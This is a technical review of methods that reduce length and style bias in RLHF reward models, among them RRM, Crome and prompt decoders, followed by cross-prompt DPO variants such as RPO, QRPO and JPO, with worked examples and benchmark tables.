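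Correcting only for length has two problems. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) notes that people usually prefer detailed answers, which also contain more words, so length will nearly always correlate with the labels. Other features can also bias the reward model, and a developer may not know which ones matter in a given dataset. Several methods therefore try to make the reward model rely more on the prompt, without a list of features to avoid.

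### How much of a margin depends on the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested an openly available 8-billion-parameter reward model on two of its training datasets. They kept the two responses in each pair but replaced the prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The differences between the two responses' rewards stayed centred around their original values, so the model kept scoring the same response higher even when neither response was related to the prompt.

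Some preference under a random prompt is reasonable, since clear writing is better than garbled writing whatever the request. To measure it, Mao and colleagues split the margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the responses, and a prompt-related part. Let m(x) be the margin between two responses under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number d for which

E[ σ( m(x) − d ) ] = 1/2,

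where E is an average over prompts. Once d has been subtracted, the model on average favours neither response until it knows the prompt. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds d without training another model. The prompt-related part is m(x) − d.

Suppose three equally likely prompts give margins of 6, 0 and 0. Then d is about 1.1, and the prompt-related parts are 4.9, −1.1 and −1.1. A plain average of the margins would be 2, but a single extreme margin has less influence on d because the logistic function flattens out for large margins.

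The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to lead to these two responses. This makes sense for short answers like "yes" and "no", which fit many prompts. But a long answer about the causes of a particular war is far more probable under its own prompt than under any other. With exact weights, nearly all the weight would fall on that prompt, and d would equal the whole margin regardless of how much the model relied on the prompt. The method therefore depends on how one approximates the weights.

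During training, Mao and colleagues calculate d for every pair in a batch, with the chosen response first, and divide the pairs into a group with small values and a group with large ones. They update the model on the first group, which includes pairs where the model's prompt-free preference is for the rejected response. The other pairs go back into the pool and can be drawn again, up to a limit. They report better results than strong baselines on standard evaluations. However, the method only selects among existing pairs, and adds none that a model could get right only by reading the prompt.

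### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM (robust reward model) adds such pairs. Liu and colleagues start from a causal diagram. The prompt and the two responses together determine a signal S, which represents how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact A, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. S affects the preference label C. A should not, but ordinary pairs can't always show whether it does. If the better response is always the longer one, the labels are the same whether or not length affects them.

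To separate the two, the researchers shuffle the dataset twice and group each example with two others. Each group has three prompts and six responses, which gives 15 possible pairs of responses under each prompt. The method uses only the 15 under the first prompt. In the table, c₁ and r₁ are the chosen and rejected responses to that prompt, and the other four are mismatched responses from the second and third examples.

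| Pairs under the first prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ against r₁ (the original pair) | 1 | c₁ wins |
| c₁ against c₂, r₂, c₃ or r₃ | 4 | c₁ wins |
| r₁ against c₂, r₂, c₃ or r₃ | 4 | r₁ wins |
| c₂ against r₂, and c₃ against r₃ | 2 | tie |
| c₂ or r₂ against c₃ or r₃ | 4 | tie |

The third row is important because the originally rejected response wins. Its label assumes that r₁ is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is usually true if a language model wrote it for that prompt. Across the eight pairs with one mismatched response, originally chosen responses win four times and lose four times, so a feature typical of chosen responses no longer predicts the label. The ties train the model not to reward such a feature when neither response fits the prompt.

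The method could add 9.8 million pairs to the original 700,000, but many of them were too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. For example, they dropped a pair if the model already gave the on-topic response more than an 80% chance of winning. About a third of the pairs they checked passed this filter, which brought the final dataset to 2.4 million pairs, about 70% of them new.

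The reward models in the main experiment started from Gemma 2 9B. They read both responses at once and output the probability that the first is better, so a tie can be given a target probability of 0.5 in training. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the difficult "Chat Hard" comparisons and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

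Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses and to make DPO pairs from the best and worst of five. ODIN, an earlier method, learns separate scores for length and quality. The table gives AlpacaEval results.

| Reward model | Use | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
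| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

With DPO, the raw win rate rose by only 2 points, while the corrected rate rose by 19. Most of the benefit was that the model's answers were about 30% shorter but similarly appealing. ODIN shortened the answers further but lowered the raw win rate. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, RRM raised the DPO model's score from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10, and ODIN scored slightly higher, at 8.39.

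In another experiment, Liu and colleagues planted an artifact by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses. They trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. In the original pairs, only winning responses have this opening. RRM's extra pairs also put it on the losing side whenever they include a borrowed response that was altered. The researchers then added the opening to a random 5% to 50% of new responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the opening more often than RRM did. A test with a planted emoji had the same result.

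### Changing one quality at a time

A borrowed response differs from an on-topic one in almost every way, so comparing them does little to teach a reward model which of two on-topic answers is more accurate. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs meant to differ in a single quality. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible.

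Suppose the question is why bread rises, and the answer is that yeast releases carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. A less accurate version might say that yeast releases oxygen, in which case the original is the chosen response. When the method instead improves a weak answer, the rewritten version is chosen. Patterns in the editor's writing therefore appear in both chosen and rejected responses, whereas Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 edit only the chosen ones.

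An edit can still change other features by accident. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore places the same two answers under an irrelevant question, such as how to reset a router, and labels them as a tie. It does this with both original and edited pairs. A tie works like a soft label of 0.5, so the target margin is zero. As with RRM, a filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

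Srivastava and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. They tested each method with a pairwise model, which reads two responses together, and a Bradley-Terry model, which scores each response separately. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
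| Gemma 2 9B | Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome scored 6 to 12 points higher than RRM on safety and 1 to 10 points higher on reasoning in all six rows, but it scored lower on Chat Hard in three of them.

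Part of this advantage came from the editor. When the open model Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini as the editor, the pairwise Gemma 2 9B model scored 85.2, and Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. The researchers take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. That seems fair, but even the smaller editor is much larger than the reward model it helps to train.

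Srivastava and colleagues also tested robustness on reWordBench, which changes RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. The benchmark's developers had not released it, but they helped the researchers rebuild it from the paper. The pairwise Gemma 2 9B model trained with Crome did best on 21 of the 23 changes, though its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

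Crome and the ordinary reward model each picked the best of several answers, and GPT-4 compared their picks. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won 67% of the comparisons without a tie in both cases, so its lead grew because ties became rarer. The researchers instead present the larger lead as evidence of robustness to rare artifacts, which are more likely to turn up in a large pool.

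The ablations compared several kinds of tied pairs, all of which improved on training with one-quality edits alone. Ties under irrelevant questions gave the best RewardBench accuracy. The best reWordBench results came from ties in which the editor rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but kept its original style. These pairs contain two good answers to the same question in different styles, which is closer to what reWordBench tests. Unlike ties under irrelevant questions, which need no editing, they require an accurate rewrite.

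### Predicting the prompt from the response

In April 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues proposed directly measuring how well a response fits its prompt's topic (*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*). They reasoned that a response that addresses its prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct what the prompt was about.

They train a prompt decoder to do this reconstruction. An existing language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the response, and a sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal state into a long list of features, of which only the 192 strongest are kept. Call this list u. The decoder is a linear map that predicts the prompt's embedding x from u, and its score is the squared error

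s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

where training fits the matrix L and the vector b. A low score means a close match.

The training data had 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different large models. The four responses share content related to the prompt but differ in style, so stylistic features do little to help predict the prompt, and the decoder learns to give them little weight.

For the test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 300 chosen responses, making half longer and half more flattering. The decoder scored the original above the rewrite 87.7% of the time. With only one response per prompt, accuracy fell to 79.3%, or to 83.3% with 80,000 prompts. The variety of responses to each prompt therefore mattered more than the number of prompts.

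The decoder distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones with 48.7% accuracy, no better than chance. This is unsurprising, since both responses in an ordinary pair address the same prompt. A correct proof and a flawed one, for example, contain much the same information about the theorem. Lu and colleagues welcome this result because it means the score adds information that the labels don't contain. But it also means the score can't identify the better of two on-topic answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favour answers that are on topic but wrong.

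To use the score in training, they add it to the margin in the Bradley-Terry loss:

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) + k(s_c − s_r) ).

If the chosen response matches the prompt more closely than the rejected one, s_c − s_r is negative and the reward model must learn a larger margin to reach the same loss; if it matches less closely, a smaller margin is enough. The best-fitting reward is the ordinary one minus k·s. In theory, a developer could get the same result by subtracting k·s from an ordinary reward model's output, which would be an easy baseline to try first.

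Safety prompts are a problem for the extra term because a good refusal may contain little of what the user asked about. The researchers switch the term off when the chosen response's score is worse than the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which affected about 7% of pairs. They set k to 64,000 for the larger model. If both numbers are on the same scale, a difference of 0.005 corresponds to 320 reward points. That is far more than an ordinary margin, so anyone reusing these settings should check the scale first.

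The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent for reward models trained on 70,000 pairs. The average counts every test pair equally.

| Reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RRM | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompt decoder | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
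| Gemma 2 2B, RRM | 57.2 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompt decoder | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 74.5 |

The decoder added 3.6 points for the larger model but beat RRM there by less than a point, and RRM had the higher average for the smaller model. The decoder's results also use the best-performing value of k. When the larger reward model picked the best of eight answers for AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the raw win rate did not change.

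### Whether mismatched responses are too easy

An answer about bread is so obviously wrong for a question about routers that a reward model could learn to detect the topic and nothing more. For example, suppose each original pair has one long response and one short one, and the long one wins 80% of the time. A reward model that uses only length gives long responses an advantage of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 points. RRM then adds eight pairs with one mismatched response each. If the model learns a large bonus for being on topic, it gets all eight right with almost no loss, and the advantage for length can stay at 1.39.

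The six tied pairs reduce the reward for length more, because a model cannot use topic to distinguish two mismatched responses. On average, four of the six contain one long and one short response, and fitting them along with the original pair lowers the advantage for length to about 0.24. But a neural network could instead learn to reward length only when a response is on topic, which would fit the ties perfectly and keep the full 1.39 advantage for the original pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that their extra pairs remove the causal arrow from the artifact to the label, since the original pairs remain in the data and a model can still fit them with the old shortcut.

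In practice, the method worked better than this calculation suggests. Leaving out the ties barely changed the DPO results, and the answers were equally short without them. The filter is a likely reason, because it kept mismatched pairs that the ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, for example when a long, well-formatted answer to another question scored almost as high as a short on-topic one. To get these pairs right, the model has to give less weight to length and formatting or more to the topic. It seems to have given at least somewhat less weight to length and formatting. In Crome, which never pairs an on-topic answer with a mismatched one, the ties clearly helped.

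Ordinary reward models may not recognise whether a response stays on topic. Lu and colleagues had a language model write two longer versions of each response to a set of general requests, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the version trained with the decoder.

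Two later papers retrained RRM. Lu and colleagues used a random tenth of the original 700,000 pairs, and Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback, one source of those pairs. There are now ten comparisons with an ordinary reward model, although their training data overlap. The table shows how many points higher or lower RRM scored than the ordinary model in each RewardBench category.

| Experiments by | Comparisons | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
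|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | +6.5 to +14.0 | 0.0 to +5.4 | −4.0 to −2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 6 | +7.4 to +13.4 | −2.8 to +5.6 | −5.9 to +32.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2 | +2.4 to +4.6 | −14.3 to −8.8 | +8.5 to +13.3 |

Only the gain on Chat Hard is consistent. Accuracy on reasoning rose in seven of the eight later comparisons, although Liu and colleagues had suggested that it suffers because artifacts matter less in mathematics and programming. The largest rise, 32.6 points, was in a model that had scored below chance.

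The losses on safety are more worrying, and Liu and colleagues foresaw a possible cause. If r₁ is a harmful answer, RRM still marks it as the winner over a harmless answer to another question. If both responses are borrowed, RRM labels them equally good even when only one is harmful. Liu and colleagues suggest using a safety model to remove such pairs. The losses were largest in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, who had to adapt the ties to a Bradley-Terry model, so the adaptation may also be partly responsible.

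A developer can make mismatched responses harder to tell from correct ones by taking them from similar prompts. If a prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb, the reward model learns much more from a rejected answer about the bombings' long-term effects than from one about bread. IOPO applies the same idea more precisely by altering constraints. When prompts are similar, though, the developer has to check that the borrowed response is worse, since it may answer both.

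### Testing whether the prompt matters

The easiest test, which Mao and colleagues used, is to measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, then measure it again after giving each pair a random prompt from elsewhere in the dataset. If accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, the model can get 25 of its 35 percentage points above chance without the right prompt. This isn't necessarily a fault, because some responses are wrong whatever the prompt, such as one that says yeast releases oxygen.

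The test is much less informative for a reward model trained with RRM or Crome, because these methods train the model to treat two responses as equal under an unrelated prompt. Its accuracy should therefore drop towards 50% even if it still relies on length under the right prompt. A related prompt that reverses the preference is a better test for these models.

To check for length bias, the developer can use pairs of nearly equal length, or report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of pairs when the chosen response is longer and 60% when it is shorter. If the longer-chosen pairs make up 60% of the test set, about their share in RRM's original training data, overall accuracy is 78%, which hides the 30-point difference. Rewriting the same answer at two lengths gives a cleaner comparison.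 When Lu and colleagues did this, their ordinary reward model scored the shorter version higher only 24.6% of the time, while the model trained with the decoder did so 48.0% of the time, close to an even split.

All three augmentation papers relied on RewardBench, which takes its prompts from existing evaluations. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The Focus category tests most directly whether the reward model uses the prompt, because the three wrong responses answer slightly different versions of the question, like the answer about the effects of the atomic bombings.

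The sixth category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. RRM's ties don't directly train a model to do this, because they always pair two off-topic responses.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best ones built on supervised fine-tuned Tülu 3 models. "Precise instructions" covers requests such as answering without the letter u.

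| Starting model | Preference data | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Tülu | 71.3 | 74.3 | 35.6 |
| 8B | Skywork | 93.7 | 62.9 | 37.5 |
| 8B | Both | 88.9 | 73.3 | 38.8 |
| 70B | Tülu | 63.2 | 79.6 | 32.5 |
| 70B | Both | 77.8 | 80.8 | 36.9 |

The choice of data changed the smaller model's Focus score by 22 points, and the larger model scored lower on Focus when trained on the same data. A bigger reward model is therefore not necessarily better at judging whether a response fits its prompt. The Skywork data gave the best results on Focus but the worst on factuality, and it made little difference to precise instructions. This suggests that recognising an off-topic answer is a separate skill from recognising a false one or one that breaks a constraint. The strongest reward model in the 2025 ranking scored 98.4 on Focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions,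 so for strong models constraints were harder to judge than relevance.

To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts practical results, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Factuality was the most predictive category. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks directly tests those skills.

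The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped much less. They had started from a different model than the one being trained, or had learned from preference data with different prompts. Even a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tülu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

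## Adding comparisons across prompts to direct preference optimisation

DPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a batch of eight preference pairs gives eight comparisons. Comparing each chosen response with the rejected responses to the other seven prompts would add 56 more. However, DPO can ignore the normalising term β log Z(x) only because it cancels when both responses have the same prompt. It generally doesn't cancel across prompts, and the methods below deal with this in different ways.

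### The contrast matrix

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, arrange each batch as a matrix with a row for every chosen response and a column for every rejected one. Suppose a batch has three prompts. Prompt x₁ asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, x₂ asks why sunlight matters for plant growth, and x₃ asks for a chilli recipe. Their chosen responses are c₁, c₂ and c₃, and their rejected responses are r₁, r₂ and r₃. With h for the implicit reward, the first row contains three margins:

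- h(x₁, c₁) − h(x₁, r₁)
- h(x₁, c₁) − h(x₂, r₂)
- h(x₁, c₁) − h(x₃, r₃)

Each response stays paired with its own prompt. The three diagonal entries of the matrix are the ordinary DPO margins, and the other six are cross-prompt comparisons, which nobody labels. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) assumes that every chosen response is better than every rejected one, but in the annotation study by Bansal and colleagues this was true of only about half of such comparisons.

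RPO gives each comparison a weight, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Yin and colleagues tried three schemes:

- Uniform weighting gives every comparison in the row the same weight, here 1/3.
- Diagonal weighting gives the same-prompt comparison a weight α and divides the rest equally. With α = 0.8, the weights in the first row are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.
- Embedding weighting gives more weight to similar prompts. A small language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where a lower temperature τ concentrates the weight on the closest prompts.

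Suppose x₁ is at distance 0 from itself, 0.3 from x₂ and 0.9 from x₃. At τ = 0.5 the exponentials are 1, 0.549 and 0.165, which add up to 1.714. Dividing by this total gives weights of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. If x₂ and x₃ are 0.8 apart, the full matrix of weights is as follows.

| | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| c₂ | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| c₃ | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The paper's printed formula uses the cosine in place of d. This would give identical prompts the smallest weight, since their cosine is the largest. The code in the appendix uses one minus the cosine, as the method requires.

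With w_ij for the weights, the loss for M chosen and N rejected responses is

−(1/MN) Σ_i Σ_j log σ( w_ij [ h(x_i, c_i) − h(x_j, r_j) ] ).

M and N can differ, and the chosen and rejected responses can come from entirely different prompts. RPO therefore also works on unpaired data, where each prompt has a single response marked good or bad.

### What the weights do to training

RPO multiplies the margin by the weight inside the logistic function. A small weight therefore makes a comparison count for less, as it would outside the function, but it also lets training keep widening the margin for longer. Suppose the margin between c₁ and r₃ has reached 3 and the weight is 0.10. The gradient separating the two responses is then proportional to 0.10 × (1 − σ(0.3)) ≈ 0.043, about nine times as large as with the weight outside, where it would be proportional to 0.10 × (1 − σ(3)) ≈ 0.005. RPO thus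 keeps pushing apart responses to unrelated prompts long after the effect of an outside weight would have become negligible.

For a same-prompt comparison, a weight inside the function has the same effect as a lower β. The weight of 0.58 turns a β of 0.1 into 0.058. In the main experiments, each GPU held eight prompts. If the other seven are unrelated, at a distance of about 0.9, the same-prompt weight at τ = 0.5 is 0.46 and the effective β is 0.046. Uniform weighting lowers it to 0.0125. Every version of RPO therefore changes the effective β as well as adding comparisons. In these experiments, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered DPO's win rate from 72.26% to 64.85%. A β below 0.1 might have helped DPO too, but the paper reports no such run.

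The cross-prompt comparisons also add less than their number suggests. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so each comparison pushes its chosen response up and its rejected response down in proportion to its weight. The rows of the matrix add up to 1, and the columns add up to 1.02, 1.04 and 0.94. Every chosen response is therefore pushed up, and every rejected response pushed down, about as much as in DPO. With uniform weights, the direction of the first update is exactly the same as in DPO. The methods diverge only after some responses have moved further than others. DPO then makes smaller updates on pairs whose own margin is wide, while RPO makes smaller updates on responses that are already well ahead of, or behind, the rest of the batch.

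### What dropping Z(x) assumes

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) groups DPO with contrastive methods, which avoid computing a normalising constant by comparing candidates that share it. Responses to different prompts don't share this constant, so the difference in reward between c₁ and r₂ also includes β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂). RPO leaves out these two terms.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, show what these terms measure. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it depends only on how their rewards are distributed. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, then Z(x) = exp(μ/β + v/(2β²)), and

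β log Z(x) = μ + v/(2β).

The first part is the reference model's average reward on the prompt. The second is larger when the reference model's responses vary more in quality, because the optimal model can then shift probability to the better ones. Dropping both parts amounts to assuming that the reference model answers the two prompts equally well and with equally varied quality. The variance has a large effect when β is small. At β = 0.1 the second part is 5v, so it differs by 1 between two prompts with the same average reward but variances of 1 and 0.8.

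Estimating Z(x) by sampling is infeasible at that setting because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that Z(x) does not cancel. They reply that similar prompts should have similar values of Z(x), and that prompts with very different values get little weight. (Their appendix writes Z where log Z belongs, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

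This is only partly convincing. Embeddings mostly capture a prompt's topic, not how well a model answers it. "Write a sentence about autumn" and "Write a sentence about autumn without the letter e" are close in topic, but the reference model will satisfy the first far more often. In the earlier example, where half of the responses satisfied one prompt and 1% satisfied the other, β log Z(x) differed by 0.39, more than a typical DPO margin early in training. The weights are also not selective enough to support the argument. Seven unrelated prompts at a distance of 0.9 together receive 54% of the weight in the row. A small weight also shrinks the useful part of a comparison as much as the error, so it limits the damage without making the comparison more accurate.

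A better defence, which the paper doesn't make, is that leaving out Z(x) makes RPO's automatic labels more sensible if the two prompts' responses vary equally in quality. Suppose the answers to x₁ are worth 8 and 7 and those to x₂ are worth 3 and 2. RPO labels the 3 as better than the 7. This is false for total reward, but the 3 is half a point above its prompt's average and the 7 is half a point below its own. The implicit reward is also measured from a level set by each prompt, so it fits these labels better than total reward does. On this reading, RPO learns whether a response is good *for its prompt*. It cannot learn that one prompt's answers are better than another's, which was the main attraction of asking a judge to compare them.

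Matrenok and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the reward. They replace each response's reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z(x) is always β(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.1, β log Z(x) is about 0.77. Training then needs no comparison at all, and simply minimises

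( q − 0.77 − h(x, y) )².

A response at the 90th percentile has a target implicit reward of 0.13, and one at the median has a target of −0.27. Only responses above the 77th percentile should become more probable. To estimate the quantiles, the developer has to sample and score several reference responses per prompt. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of test cases before training, 30.2% (± 1.4 points) after DPO and 32.7% (± 1.0 points) after this method.

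### RPO's results and their sampling error

Yin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Anthropic-HH). For embedding weighting, they set τ to 0.5 for paired data and 0.75 for unpaired data. They then used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set.

| Training | Win rate | Behind paired embedding weighting by | 95% margin of error for the difference |
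|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26% | 6.3 points | ±7.4 |
| RPO, uniform | 68.36% | 10.2 points | ±7.6 |
| RPO, diagonal (α = 0.8) | 69.92% | 8.6 points | ±7.5 |
| RPO, embedding, unpaired | 75.00% | 3.5 points | ±7.3 |
| RPO, embedding, paired | 78.52% | – | – |

The paper doesn't report margins of error, but they can be calculated from the number of test prompts. The appendix gives 256 comparisons per win rate, and all five rates correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 256. The standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 points for DPO and 2.6 for the best version of RPO. The standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.8 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 7.4 points, so RPO's 6.3-point lead over DPO is within sampling error.

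This calculation treats the two results as independent, but both models answered the same prompts, which usually makes a difference easier to detect. RPO won 201 comparisons and DPO won 185. That difference of 16 would be statistically significant if the two models had different outcomes on at most 66 prompts. Independent results would differ on about 95 prompts, but the paper doesn't report the actual number.

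Yin and colleagues conclude from the uniform and diagonal results that unrelated prompts make poor comparisons, but those two versions trailed DPO by only 3.9 and 2.3 points, well within the margin of error. Embedding weighting beat both by more than the margin, so the choice of weights seems to matter. It is less clear whether similarity between prompts explains the gain. In a batch of mostly unrelated prompts, embedding weighting is close to diagonal weighting with α at about 0.46. The win rate was 68.36% with a same-prompt weight of 0.125 (uniform), 78.52% at around 0.46 (embedding), 69.92% at 0.8 (diagonal) and 72.26% at 1 (DPO). Either the few similar prompts in each batch help a great deal, or some of the peak at 0.46 is luck. Shuffling the cross-prompt weights within each row would test this, because it would keep the same-prompt weight fixed while removing the link between similarity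 and the other weights.

The other experiments strengthen the case for RPO over DPO. The last row below is a general test with 805 prompts.

| Model and test | DPO | KTO | RPO, unpaired | RPO, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Anthropic-HH | 63.67 | 67.78 | 61.33 | 68.75 |
| Llama 2 13B, Anthropic-HH | 63.28 | 71.48 | 70.31 | 72.66 |
| Mistral 7B, Anthropic-HH | 72.26 | 61.13 | 75.00 | 78.52 |
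| Mistral 7B, summaries | 48.83 | 39.45 | 50.39 | 50.00 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | 30.84 | 15.06 | 31.24 | 38.88 |

Paired RPO led DPO by 9.4 points on the 13-billion-parameter Llama model (margin of error 8.0) and by 8.0 points on AlpacaEval (margin of error 4.6). On Anthropic-HH, its lead averaged 6.9 points across the three models, with a margin of about 4.6 if the three results are independent. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain these gains, but the margins cover only the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs, and the AlpacaEval figures aren't corrected for length. Paired RPO led KTO, a method for unpaired data, by only about a point on the Llama models.

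The batch-size ablation is weaker evidence. With 2, 4, 6 and 8 prompts per GPU, RPO's win rates were 71.48%, 74.60%, 74.61% and 78.52%, a rise of 7.0 points with a margin of error of 7.5. Yin and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger contrast matrix. But a larger matrix also lowers the effective β for same-prompt pairs, and the total batch grew from 16 to 64 unless they changed the number of GPUs. They ran DPO only with 8 prompts per GPU, so it is unclear whether it would have improved in the same way.

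### Counting the prompt's own probability

Bansal and colleagues trained on cross-prompt comparisons that a judge had actually labelled. Their method, joint preference optimisation (JPO), uses the probability of the prompt and response together. If the pair (x₁, y₁) beats (x₂, y₂), the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(x₁, y₁) / π_ref(x₁, y₁)] − β log[π(x₂, y₂) / π_ref(x₂, y₂)] ).

(The paper prints it without the minus sign.) Here π(x, y) is the probability that the language model would write the prompt and then the response, which is π(x) times π(y|x). Each of the two terms therefore splits into

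h(x, y) + β log[π(x) / π_ref(x)].

The second part depends only on the prompt. It cancels when both responses have the same prompt, which leaves the DPO loss.

Bansal and colleagues describe this part only as a correction factor, but it turns out to be just what RPO lacks. Suppose that the usual objective, reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, applies to whole prompt-response pairs. The optimal model is then

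π(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_all,

where Z_all is one constant for all prompts. Adding up the probabilities of all responses to a prompt gives π(x) = π_ref(x) Z(x) / Z_all, so

β log[π(x) / π_ref(x)] = β log Z(x) − β log Z_all.

The prompt's log-ratio equals the missing β log Z(x), apart from a constant that cancels in every comparison. So in theory, JPO can compare rewards across prompts without assuming that the reference model answers them equally well.

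With JPO, the model can satisfy a label by changing the probabilities of the prompts, without improving either response. For example, raising the first prompt's log-ratio by 1.5 and lowering the second's by 1.5 produces a margin of 0.3 at β = 0.1. This is useful if the first answer won because its prompt was easier. But a Reddit post is much longer than its summary, so small changes across the post's many words could account for most of the margin even when annotators based their choice on the summaries. A developer who adapts DPO code for JPO also has to include the prompt's tokens in the log-ratios, because standard implementations leave them out.

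The experiments used Mistral 7B. ChatGPT labelled the training comparisons. After training, it also judged the models' answers to 500 test prompts per dataset against the datasets' own responses.

| Training | Summaries | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO, all labels of both kinds | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| JPO, half of each kind | 71.9% | – |
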